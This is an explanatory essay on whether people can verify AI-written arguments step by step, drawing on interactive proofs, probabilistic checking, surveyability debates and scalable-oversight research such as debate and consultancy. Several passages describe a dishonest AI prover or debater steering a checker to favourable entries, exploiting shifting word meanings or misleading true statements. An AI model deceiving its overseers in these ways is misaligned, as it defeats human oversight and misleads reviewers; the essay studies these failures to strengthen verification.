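# Can people verify AI arguments by checking them step by step? The limits set by effort, fatigue and expertise

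## What it means to check an argument you could not have written

AI systems now write proofs, audits, plans and analyses for people who could not have produced them and often have no time to read them through. Readers often check such an argument piece by piece. They look up a source, redo a calculation, question a premise, and accept the conclusion if the pieces hold up. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on logic and partly on what a person can do with limited time and attention. Research on this question comes from theoretical computer science, experiments with human judges and work on supervising AI.

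*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the running example of an AI system that proposes a conference schedule and argues that it has no conflicts. This means that every session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. The organiser has the records but can inspect only some of the entries. She notices that someone called Lee is both keynote speaker and panelist, and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The system must show her where both sessions are in the schedule. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, she has found a conflict without reading the rest of the schedule or building one of her own.

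The AI system in this story is the prover, the party that supplies the argument and may be mistaken or dishonest. The organiser is the verifier, who checks the argument and decides whether to accept it. The whole claim is the statement she must accept or reject, in this case that the schedule has no conflicts. A step is one premise, inference, calculation or source citation in the argument for it, such as "Lee's keynote ends before the panel begins". Comparing Lee's two entries is a local check, because it tests only one step or requirement. Checking the entire schedule against all the records in a single pass would be a one-shot check.

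One failed local check is enough to reject the schedule. But if the panel had started at 10:30, the check would have passed, and the organiser would have learned only that this pair of sessions is fine.

She also learns nothing about how the system arrived at its schedule. Zhang and colleagues note from earlier research that an AI model's account of its own answer can leave out the factors that produced that answer, so she would be unwise to read the account as a report of the model's workings. She can still compare it with the records. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency, meaning that the verifier decides from evidence about the claim, without access to the inside of the model.

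### Two ways for a review to fail

A review can accept a false claim, and it can reject a true one. The standard names for protection against these failures come from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s to study how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover that it does not trust. Soundness is a limit on how often a review accepts a false claim. Completeness is a guarantee on how often it accepts a true claim that the prover honestly defends. With δ and γ as the two error rates that the verifier is willing to tolerate, the requirements are:

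- if the whole claim is false, Pr(accept) ≤ δ, whatever the prover does;
- if the whole claim is true and the prover is honest, Pr(accept) ≥ 1 − γ.

If δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.10, the organiser accepts a schedule with a conflict at most 5% of the time and a schedule without one at least 90% of the time.

Soundness is a demanding standard because it must hold whatever the prover does. A review that catches careless mistakes is not sound in this sense if a prover could defeat it by steering the organiser away from the bad entries, however well it performs on average. δ limits the chance that a false claim is accepted, which is different from the chance that an accepted claim is false. Suppose the organiser reviews 100 schedules and 90 of them contain conflicts. At the limits just given, she accepts on average 4.5 of the bad schedules and 9 of the 10 good ones, so a third of what she accepts is wrong.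 That share depends on how many of the submitted schedules were bad, as well as on how reliably she reviews them.

An organiser who rejects every schedule has perfect soundness, because she never accepts a false claim, but her completeness is zero and she ends up with no conference programme. Accepting every schedule gives perfect completeness and zero soundness. A cautious reviewer can drift towards rejecting everything without intending to. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a review ends in rejection if it runs out of rounds before enough checks have passed, so an organiser with a lot to check and little time will reject good schedules along with bad ones.

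Adding checks to a review can also introduce errors. Each extra check makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but it can also lead to a true claim being rejected, because the system may cite the wrong record or the organiser may misread a time. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly. People make mistakes when checking, so the classical guarantees do not carry over to them unchanged.

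### Why checking is often cheaper than producing

Checking an argument often takes much less work than writing it. Suppose an AI system offers x = 2 as a solution of x⁵ − x − 30 = 0. Fifth-degree equations have no general formula like the one for quadratics, but a reader can check the answer without one by substituting 2, which gives 32 − 2 − 30 = 0. This shows that 2 is a solution, though she would need a further argument to show that it is the only real one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. Given only the product of two 1000-digit primes, it is practically impossible to find the primes, but testing a proposed pair takes a split second.

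Anyone who can test candidate solutions can in principle find one by proposing and testing candidates one after another, so finding a solution differs from checking one in the effort this search takes, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, the best-known open problem in theoretical computer science. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to arguments. Each statement can be drawn as a point and each valid deduction as an arrow between points. Producing an argument then means finding a route from the premises to the conclusion among many dead ends, while checking it means examining each arrow on a given route. Someone who could never have found a route of forty arrows can still check it by examining those forty arrows.

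A reader can check an argument step by step only if every step is stated and she can recognise each one as valid. A long argument in prose usually meets neither condition. Writers leave premises unstated, change what a word means from one page to the next, and cite sources that the reader must find and read herself. The reader then spends much of her effort working out what the steps are.

The analogy with P versus NP also makes checking seem easier than it may be. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy leaves out the problems where checking is hard. Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is mostly about how much AI can gain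 from tasks that are easy to check, but it also lists everyday exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes years to test but only a moment to propose. In an opinion essay, Monperrus makes the same complaint about peer review: AI can generate a paper in minutes, but each submission takes reviewers hours.

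Part of the confusion is that "checking" covers both finding possible flaws and judging whether they are real. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, using the example of a language model that writes an entire codebase. He concedes that people would struggle to evaluate the code reliably because they are not very good at finding subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can judge far more easily whether it is real. Judging a flaw that someone else has located resembles substituting 2 into the equation, whereas locating the flaw requires a search, which takes the effort that checking was supposed to save. A person alone with a forty-page argument has to do both, so Leike's principle is much less reassuring in her case.

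Tests of AI models give some support to the idea that checking an argument is easier than producing one, though they don't measure how well people check. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, had three models grade the steps of their own solutions and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, the models agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. A model that marked every step "correct" would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right, so its checking score would equal its solving score without any checking. Only the margin above that level is evidence of checking skill. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which traces the asymmetry to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, also cites cases in which models seem to generate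 better than they verify.

Preparation can make a claim easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of test cases spares the reviewer much of the tedium of reading code. The organiser can prepare in a similar way by writing out every requirement that a conflict-free schedule must meet before she questions the system. Checking the schedule then becomes a long series of small comparisons. Because she fixes the list in advance, nothing the system says later can change what she checks.

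### Supervising a system that knows more than you do

AI researchers came to these questions through training. A developer who rewards a model for answers that people approve of needs those people to be able to tell good answers from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far this is possible. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on seeing them done. The paper compares these two levels to P and NP. At a third level, answers can have flaws too subtle for the human judge to detect, so direct approval is no longer reliable. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turns the problem into an experimental design. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, and experts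 grade the result only at the end.

Scalable oversight refers to methods a weaker overseer uses to supervise a system whose work the overseer cannot fully evaluate unaided. The term dates to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make effective use of limited human supervision. Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

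Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in short turns before a human judge, and each gains only by winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question in any given setting. If the claim holds, the judge can leave the search for flaws to an opponent with every incentive to find them, and has the easier job of judging the debate.

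*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single expert with no opponent argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and takes the judge's questions. The conference organiser is in much the same position as the judge, as is nearly anyone who asks a chatbot to defend its answer, except that they do not know how often their consultant is wrong.

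These methods are still used mostly in research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a frontier AI company uses such protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank the competing approaches. Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. A reader may therefore be unable to check an argument because she lacks the knowledge to follow it, or because she lacks the time even though she could follow every line.

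### From passed checks to the whole claim

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a general hope behind step-by-step review, which is that people can split a task that is too hard to judge into subtasks they can judge, and then use those judgments to judge the main task. Suppose the organiser does this and all twenty of her local checks pass. What she can conclude depends on three questions, and a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another.

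A person checking an argument needs to know whether its steps support the claim. Suppose she is checking that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and her list of requirements covers speakers but omits rooms. Every item on the list can be true while two sessions occupy the same room at the same hour, and checking the list more carefully would not help her. The list needs coverage, which means that if the whole claim is false, at least one listed step or requirement must fail.

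Even if a verifier has a complete list of the schedule's requirements, her twenty checks may not expose a flaw if she lets the AI system choose which entries to show her. It could show her twenty requirements that the schedule meets. If she draws requirements at random from the full list, a schedule with a conflict has a known chance of failing each check, whatever the system replies. The false-pass probability measures how well a check exposes flaws. It is the chance that a false claim passes a given check when the verifier carries out that check correctly.

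Execution reliability is the chance that a person carries out a given check correctly. Most people would correctly compare two session times, but the same people may lack the attention, knowledge or time to follow a long proof in a single pass. This chance can't be derived from a theorem. Zhang and colleagues assume bounds on it in their proofs and use a second AI model as the verifier in their simulations, so estimating it for an actual organiser requires studies of people.

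## How correct-looking steps can add up to a false claim

A reader can find every step of an argument convincing and still accept a false claim. Sometimes each step has a small risk of error, and the risks add up over a long argument. In other cases every step is true, but together the steps do not establish the claim. Checking each step more carefully reduces the risk of accepting a false step, but it does not help when true steps fail to establish the claim.

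### Small doubts in a long argument

Suppose that a claim follows if all n steps of an argument are true, and that pᵢ is the chance that step i is true. If the steps are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chances multiply:

Pr(all steps true) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A reader who is 99% sure of each of 100 steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

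Steps in real arguments are seldom independent, since they often share a source or an assumption. The union bound holds either way. With εᵢ = 1 − pᵢ as the chance that step i is false:

Pr(at least one step false) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Adding up each step's chance of error gives an upper limit on the chance that the argument contains an error. The sum can be too high because it counts a case with two errors twice. If each step is 99% likely to be correct, an argument of 50 steps has at most a 50% chance of containing an error. For 100 steps the limit is 100%, which gives the reader no information.

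A reader can work backwards from the confidence she wants in an argument. To be 95% sure that all of 50 steps are true, she can allow a total risk of 5%, or 0.1% per step. Treating the steps as independent and multiplying their probabilities gives nearly the same figure, since 0.95^(1/50) ≈ 0.999. She must therefore be about 99.9% sure of each step, which is a lot to ask of anyone judging prose. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar problem in *Debate update*, from debates they held on physics questions before human judges. Two honest arguments had each grown to around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

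David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that nobody is completely certain of the total of a long column of figures. If every single addition were certain, the total would be too, so he concluded that even the single additions are only highly probable. He added that a mathematician becomes more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his colleagues approve it. But the mathematician's estimate of his own reliability is also fallible, as is his judgment of that estimate, and Hume argued that repeating such doubts would eventually leave no belief at all. This last argument is much weaker, because uncertainty about an error rate does not by itself raise it. Someone who doesn't know whether she errs once in 100 steps or once in 300 still has good reason to trust most of her steps.

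If a reader is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, the chance that all are true can be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the errors are correlated. It is 99% if all the errors would have the same cause. Suppose an AI system copied 100 session times from one calendar, and there is a 1% chance that the calendar was set to the wrong time zone. Then either every time is right or every time is wrong. The chance is 0 if exactly one of the 100 steps is false and the reader has no idea which. She can be 99% sure of any given step, although the argument certainly contains an error. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build arguments rather like this, with a flaw that neither side can locate.

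Barnes and Christiano also give a small example of how to combine the probabilities of an argument's claims correctly. A debater's argument rests on claims A and B. His opponent thinks each is 50% likely but knows that they cannot both be true. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance that both hold, when the real chance is zero. To avoid this error, Barnes and Christiano had debaters state the probability of each answer assuming the earlier answers were right, so that B gets 0% once A is granted. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the exact chance that every claim holds, whether or not the claims are independent. Few readers could estimate these probabilities for a long argument, though, and the union bound is useful because it doesn't require them.

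### Accepting every step but not the whole

A reader who has approved every step of a long argument may still expect a mistake somewhere in it. Makinson (1965) described a similar case in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes each statement in his book, but because readers have found errors in his earlier books, he also believes, and writes in the preface, that at least one statement in this book is false. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

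Makinson tentatively answered that each belief can be rational while the set of them is not. He admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence: to make the set rational, the author has to change some of his beliefs, even though he has good grounds for every one.

The main reply is to give up the rule that anyone who accepts A and accepts B must also accept "A and B". Suppose a reader accepts whatever she thinks is at least 95% likely. If she is 99% sure of each of several independent steps, she can accept any one of them, and five of them together (95.1%), but not six (94.1%), without contradicting herself. But arguments work by combining accepted premises, so a reader who never combined any could learn nothing from a proof. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, calls the rule unreliable under uncertainty but restores part of it as a "lossy" rule.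 He had also come to think that a person can sometimes reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. In practice, someone who approves each step of an AI system's argument is not committed to its conclusion, and she has to keep track of how the risk of error adds up across the steps.

### What a flaw does to the conclusion

The 37% in the first example is the chance that all 100 steps are true. The claim itself may be more likely to be true than that, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians widely accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error 11 years later, as Plus Magazine recounts. The error took away the reason people had for believing the theorem, but the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang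 Haken proved it in the 1970s, and Wilson notes that ideas from Kempe's paper reappeared in their proof.

The conference organiser knows that her schedule has a conflict once she finds one failed requirement, but someone who finds a false premise in an argument usually learns only that this argument fails. The reader is then left with whatever she had reason to believe without it.

How much a flaw weakens an argument depends on how the argument is built. In a chain, each step rests on the one before, so one flaw leaves the conclusion unsupported. Converging evidence consists of separate reasons for the same claim. Suppose a reader initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then finds five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true become 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, which is a probability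 of about 99.6%. If two of the five pieces turn out to be worthless, the odds are still 27 to 1, or about 96%.

This calculation holds only if the five pieces of evidence are independent. If they are news reports that all copy one press release, she has one piece of evidence, and her odds are 3 to 1. A shared source makes converging evidence weaker than it looks, although it makes a chain more likely to be free of error than the product rule suggests, as with the calendar. An AI system trying to persuade her can also cite only the reports that favour its answer.

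Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument too long to check in full if it could be wrong only by containing many flaws. But they found that honest arguments can also be long chains that depend on every step, so a reader can't dismiss every argument of that kind.

### True steps that do not establish the claim

A list of steps has coverage if the claim must be true whenever every listed step is true. Suppose an organiser wants to verify that a schedule of 40 sessions, each with one speaker and one room, has no clashes. She checks that each session fits its speaker's availability (40 checks) and its room's availability (40 checks), and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker (780 pairs). She makes no mistakes, and all 860 checks pass. But the schedule puts two workshops with different speakers in Room 2 at 14:00. Both fit the room's availability because it is open all afternoon.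 Her list lacks coverage because it doesn't include checking whether overlapping sessions share a room. The claim that the schedule has no clashes is therefore false, even though every step is certain and the product rule gives 100%.

The organiser could have avoided this by starting from the ways the claim could be false. The definition of a conflict-free schedule gives her all four kinds of conflict, so she can prove that a list built from it covers every way the claim could be false. Few important claims come with such a definition. For example, nobody can list every way a plan could turn out to be unsafe.

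A reader who is unsure about coverage can include that doubt in the union bound. If κ is the chance that the list lacks coverage, then:

Pr(claim false) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ + κ

If a reader is 99.9% sure of each of 50 steps, and has a 10% doubt that the steps cover everything the claim requires, she can be at least 85% sure of the claim. Checking until she was certain of every step would raise that to only 90%.

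The simplest way for correct steps to fall short of proving a claim is to miss some of the cases it covers. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who tested only those 40 cases could conclude that it always gives a prime, but n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

An argument can also depend on an unstated premise. If Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:30, the sessions do not overlap, but Lee can attend both in full only if the rooms are next to each other. Kempe made this kind of mistake. When a region had five neighbours, his method sometimes required recolouring the map twice. Each recolouring is valid by itself, and Kempe took for granted that he could do both. Heawood produced a map on which the two interfere with each other.

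Words can change meaning during an argument. An AI system might show that Lee is "available" on Friday, meaning she has no other booking, and twenty steps later use "available" to mean she will be in the city. Both statements may be true in their own sense, and a reader who checks them separately will probably accept both. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited him. For AI debaters, they suggest saving a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the dispute.

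Circular arguments easily pass when a reader checks each step on its own. "If the room list is right, the schedule is right" and "if the schedule is right, the room list is right" can both be true when the list and the schedule contain the same mistake. A reader would notice a circle of two steps, but she would notice one of thirty only by keeping track of what each step depends on.

The hardest arguments to challenge are those made of true statements that together suggest something false. Suppose the system reports that every speaker received the schedule and that no speaker objected. The organiser concludes that all of them have agreed to their times, but the email went out at midnight and nobody has read it. Barnes and Christiano saw dishonest debaters argue this way. The rules required the honest debater to dispute one claim, and none of the claims was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore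 added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything said in that round, so that the honest debater could attack the implication itself. This question is a check on coverage, but it is no longer a local check, because the judge has to consider the round's claims together to answer it.

### Following each step and grasping the whole

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise probably from the 1620s, René Descartes considered how a person can be certain of an argument too long to hold in mind. He compared a deduction to a long chain. People can know that the last link is connected to the first without seeing all the links at once, provided they have gone through them in order and remember that each joined the next. Their certainty then rests partly on memory. In Rule VII, Descartes told readers to go through every item in one uninterrupted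 movement of thought and to include them all in an adequate and orderly enumeration, which comes close to requiring them to check every step. In Rule XI, he advised them also to reflect on how the truths relate to one another and to grasp as many as possible together, which they cannot do by checking each step separately.

Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that the order of the syllogisms in a proof matters much more than the syllogisms themselves. Hamami and Morris quote him in *Rationality in Mathematical Proofs* (2023) to argue against seeing a proof as just a series of valid steps. In *Understanding in Mathematics* (2023), they argue that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it.

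Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem led to a dispute about what counts as a proof. They used more than 1,200 hours of computer time to analyse about 2,000 configurations of regions, and said that nobody could check that part by hand. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 response. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be convincing, translatable into a formal language, and surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and verify it. Nobody could survey this one in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to rely on a machine, and they knew from experience that it was reliable, so Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem in something like the way scientists know the result of an experiment. He compared them to imaginary Martians who accept whatever a mathematical genius called Simon tells them.

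Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, since a proof that nobody can follow may still be a good one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that calculation is partly empirical whoever does it, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Their view fits Appel's recollection of an early talk about the result, where listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer and those under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation. Teller seems right about what a proof is, but his point gives little help to someone who has to decide whether to accept an argument that may be flawless when she can't find that out by reading it.

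*The surveyability of long proofs* (2009) defends the traditional view with a different argument. It holds that nearly all mathematical knowledge rests on long proofs, but that these remain surveyable because their parts are spread through the written archive of mathematics. This gives more reason to trust established results than to trust an argument an AI system has just written, because nobody else has read its new steps.

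Secco and Pereira also complain that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying it step by step. Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, proposed calling a proof locally surveyable if a person can follow each step from the last, and globally surveyable if she can grasp how the steps together prove the theorem. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, classes the four-colour proof as globally but not locally surveyable, because its general idea is clear but it has far too many steps to follow. An AI system's argument in hundreds of short, simple steps may be locally but not globally surveyable, since a reader can confirm any step without seeing why the steps together are enough to prove the conclusion.

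Besides Bassler's two kinds of surveyability, Lamberov distinguishes a third, taken from earlier work, in which a person understands elementary steps as a group. He calls it "mesoscopic" and likens it to geometric intuition, though he concedes that its links with intuition and rigour need further study. Kempe's proof illustrates why this middle level matters. Its plan was sound enough for later mathematicians to reuse, and each recolouring was legitimate on its own, but a reader had to consider two recolourings together to find the mistake.

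## How much a sample of passed checks proves

A reader who cannot check every step of an argument can check some of them, but must then decide how much the passed checks prove. We assume for now that she makes no mistakes in checking, since mistakes would only increase the number of checks she needs. How much a passed check proves then depends on how likely it was to fail if the claim were false.

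### Drawing requirements at random

Zhang and colleagues use a schedule of ten sessions as an example. Each session has one requirement, that its speakers and room are available. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions adds two more, one about shared speakers and one about shared rooms, which makes 100 in all. Suppose exactly one requirement fails, because Lee's keynote overlaps her panel. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it, she finds the conflict with probability 1/100.

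If she draws again from the full list each time, the chance that she still hasn't found the conflict after k draws is 0.99ᵏ. For a list of J requirements of which v fail:

Pr(all k draws pass) = (1 − v/J)ᵏ

To push this below a limit δ, she needs k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − v/J). With J = 100, v = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is 299 draws, three times the length of the list, because she keeps drawing requirements she has already checked. If she sets each requirement aside after checking it, the formula becomes

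Pr(all k checks pass) = C(J − v, k) / C(J, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one violation this is simply 1 − k/J, so she needs 95 distinct requirements. Five more checks would finish the list and leave no doubt at all, so sampling has saved her almost nothing.

A smaller sample is weak evidence. A schedule with one conflict passes 20 distinct checks 80% of the time. If she initially thought the schedule was equally likely to have one conflict or none, 20 passes would lower her probability of a conflict only from 50% to about 44%.

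If the schedule breaks ten requirements, 29 draws with replacement are enough, or 25 distinct requirements. She can use these numbers only if she has reason to believe that any bad schedule breaks at least ten requirements. A calendar set to the wrong time zone might break that many, but a single double-booked speaker breaks only one. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 1/J as the chance that a random draw finds a violation, a minimum that holds for every schedule with a conflict.

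With replacement, the number of draws the checker needs depends on the share of requirements that fail, not on the length of the list. If 100,000 of a million requirements fail, 29 draws still suffice, but if only one fails, she needs about three million. Twenty-nine passes are therefore good evidence that fewer than a tenth of the requirements fail. An argument that depends on every step requires that none fail, and 29 passes are very poor evidence of that.

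Some conclusions hold even if a few of the judgments behind them are wrong. Suppose an AI system labels 10,000 customer reviews, finds 7,000 positive, and concludes that most are positive. If that conclusion is false, at least 2,000 labels, a fifth of the total, must be wrong, and checking 14 labels at random will find an error with at least 95% probability. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the judgments it relies on are changed. The output can then be false only if more than that share of the judgments are wrong, so a random sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε is likely to include a wrong one. In a test on computations with up to 67 million judgments, the paper's checking program looked up a median of about 76. An image classifier made those judgments, so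 the test doesn't show how well people would make them.

Sampling can also lead a verifier to reject an honest prover's report. If the system had mislabelled 2% of the reviews by accident, 14 draws would include at least one of those mistakes about a quarter of the time, even though the conclusion was right. To accept such reports, a verifier has to tolerate a few wrong labels, and she needs a larger sample to do so safely.

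### Testing a matrix product

For some claims, a single local check is far stronger evidence than checking one item drawn at random from a list. The standard example is a test for matrices (tables of numbers) that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Each entry in the product AB of two matrices is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, and the whole product takes a billion by the schoolbook method.

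Suppose an AI system supplies a matrix C and claims that AB = C. A verifier could recompute an entry picked at random, but if one entry is wrong she finds it with probability one in a million. She would have to recompute half a million distinct entries for an even chance. Freivalds' test works differently:

1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives a list of numbers, and multiply A by that list. The result is A(Br).
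3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject the claim if the two results differ anywhere.

This takes about three million multiplications. Since A(Br) always equals (AB)r, a correct C passes every time.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the coin flips give r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8), A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so the claim fails the check. It also fails for r = (1, 1). It passes for (1, 0) and (0, 0) because the wrong entry is multiplied by zero. The check therefore catches the error for two of the four equally likely values of r.

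The chance is at least half for matrices of any size and for any pattern of errors, as Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes, prove. Let D = AB − C, and suppose that its entry in row i and column j, written dᵢⱼ, is not zero. The claim passes only if every number in the list Dr is zero, and the i-th number is

dᵢⱼrⱼ + (terms that depend on the other coins)

If all the other coins are tossed first, the terms in brackets are fixed before the last coin sets rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by dᵢⱼ, which is not zero, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values. The verifier therefore has at least a one-in-two chance of seeing a difference. Other errors in C cannot bring that chance below half, because the argument holds whatever the other terms are.

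If she flips new coins for each round, a wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. Five rounds take 15 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product passes all five with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. Alexandrova and Lei add that she can lower the bound for each round by drawing the entries of r from a wider range. In arithmetic modulo 101, where every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, she can draw them from 0 to 100, and a wrong product then passes one round with probability at most 1/101.

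The system must commit to C before the verifier tosses her coins. If it could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of the small example without affecting the check.

### Why the matrix test is so much stronger

*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) lists both recomputing random entries and Freivalds' test as ways to check a matrix product. When only one entry is wrong, recomputing random entries takes about as long, up to minor factors, as multiplying the matrices in full. Freivalds' test takes the same time however many entries are wrong, because it combines entries. Each number in Cr is the sum of about half the entries in a row, chosen at random, so an error anywhere in the row changes about half of the possible sums.

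Error-correcting codes, which lengthen a message so that a reader can recover it from a damaged copy, use the same idea. One such code finds the polynomial of degree at most 99 that passes through 100 given numbers at the points 1 to 100. It then lists the polynomial's values at 10,000 points, using arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 10,000. Two different polynomials of degree at most 99 can agree at no more than 99 points, so changing even one of the original numbers changes at least 9,901 of the 10,000 values. Comparing the two lists of values at one random point therefore reveals the change more than 99% of the time, while comparing the original lists at one random place would reveal a single changed number only 1% of the time. Copying the 100 numbers a hundred times would not help, because the changed number would still make up only 1% of the longer list.

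To use such a code, a verifier has to know what the value at her random point should be. In the matrix test she can find it with little computation, because she can compute (AB)r without computing AB. For the schedule, the organiser could ask for a random combination of the 100 results, with 0 for a requirement that holds and 1 for one that fails, but to know the right answer she would have to check every requirement in it. The prover would have to supply the combinations, and the organiser would need some way to tell whether they were genuine. Theorists of interactive proofs found ways to do this for a very large class of claims.

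### Questions with secret coins

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines a proof as a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier, a program that can toss coins and whose running time can grow only as a fixed power of the claim's length. The verifier must almost always accept a true claim if the prover follows the rules (completeness), and almost always reject a false claim whatever the prover does (soundness). Repeating the conversation can make both error rates as small as needed.

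One of their examples is about square numbers. In arithmetic modulo 7, the non-zero squares are 1, 2 and 4. The prover claims that 3 is not a square. To test this, the verifier picks a random non-zero number z, tosses a coin in secret, and sends the prover z² for heads or 3z² for tails. With z = 2 these are 4 and 5. Because the claim is true, heads always produces a square and tails never does, so a prover who can recognise squares can always tell how the coin landed. If the prover had falsely claimed that 2 is not a square, the verifier would send z² or 2z². Both are squares, each equally likely to be any of the three, so the prover could only guess, and would get n tosses right with probability 1/2ⁿ.

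Anyone can list the squares modulo 7, but nobody knew a fast way to recognise squares modulo a very large number whose factors are unknown. The verifier can still check a prover's claim about whether a number is such a square. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier need not trust the prover or know how it works, as long as it can trust that its own coin tosses are random.

Later theorems extended interactive proofs to every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes astronomically long. An honest prover may then need that long too. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) studies protocols for feasible computations, in which the prover's work stays manageable and the verifier's time grows little faster than the length of the input.

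### Written proofs that a few random probes can test

The prover can also write everything down in advance. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) shows that any formal proof can be rewritten as a "transparent proof", which a program can test by reading a few randomly chosen places. The researchers had in mind proofs too long for any one person to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, at an estimated 15,000 pages. The testing time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. For a proof of a billion symbols, the logarithm to base 2 is about 30.

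The rewritten proof is longer. Rewriting a proof of length N takes time about N^(1+ε), for any chosen ε > 0, and this also limits the new proof's length. With ε = 0.1 and constant factors ignored, a billion symbols become at most about eight billion. A smaller ε gives a shorter proof but makes the checker's work grow faster.

Babai and colleagues also require the theorem to be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise the prover could supply a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker that reads only a few places would miss the substitution. If a written proof has a noticeable chance of passing, the theorem is guaranteed to have a correct proof, but the written one may still contain wrong digits. A further procedure can repair them one at a time.

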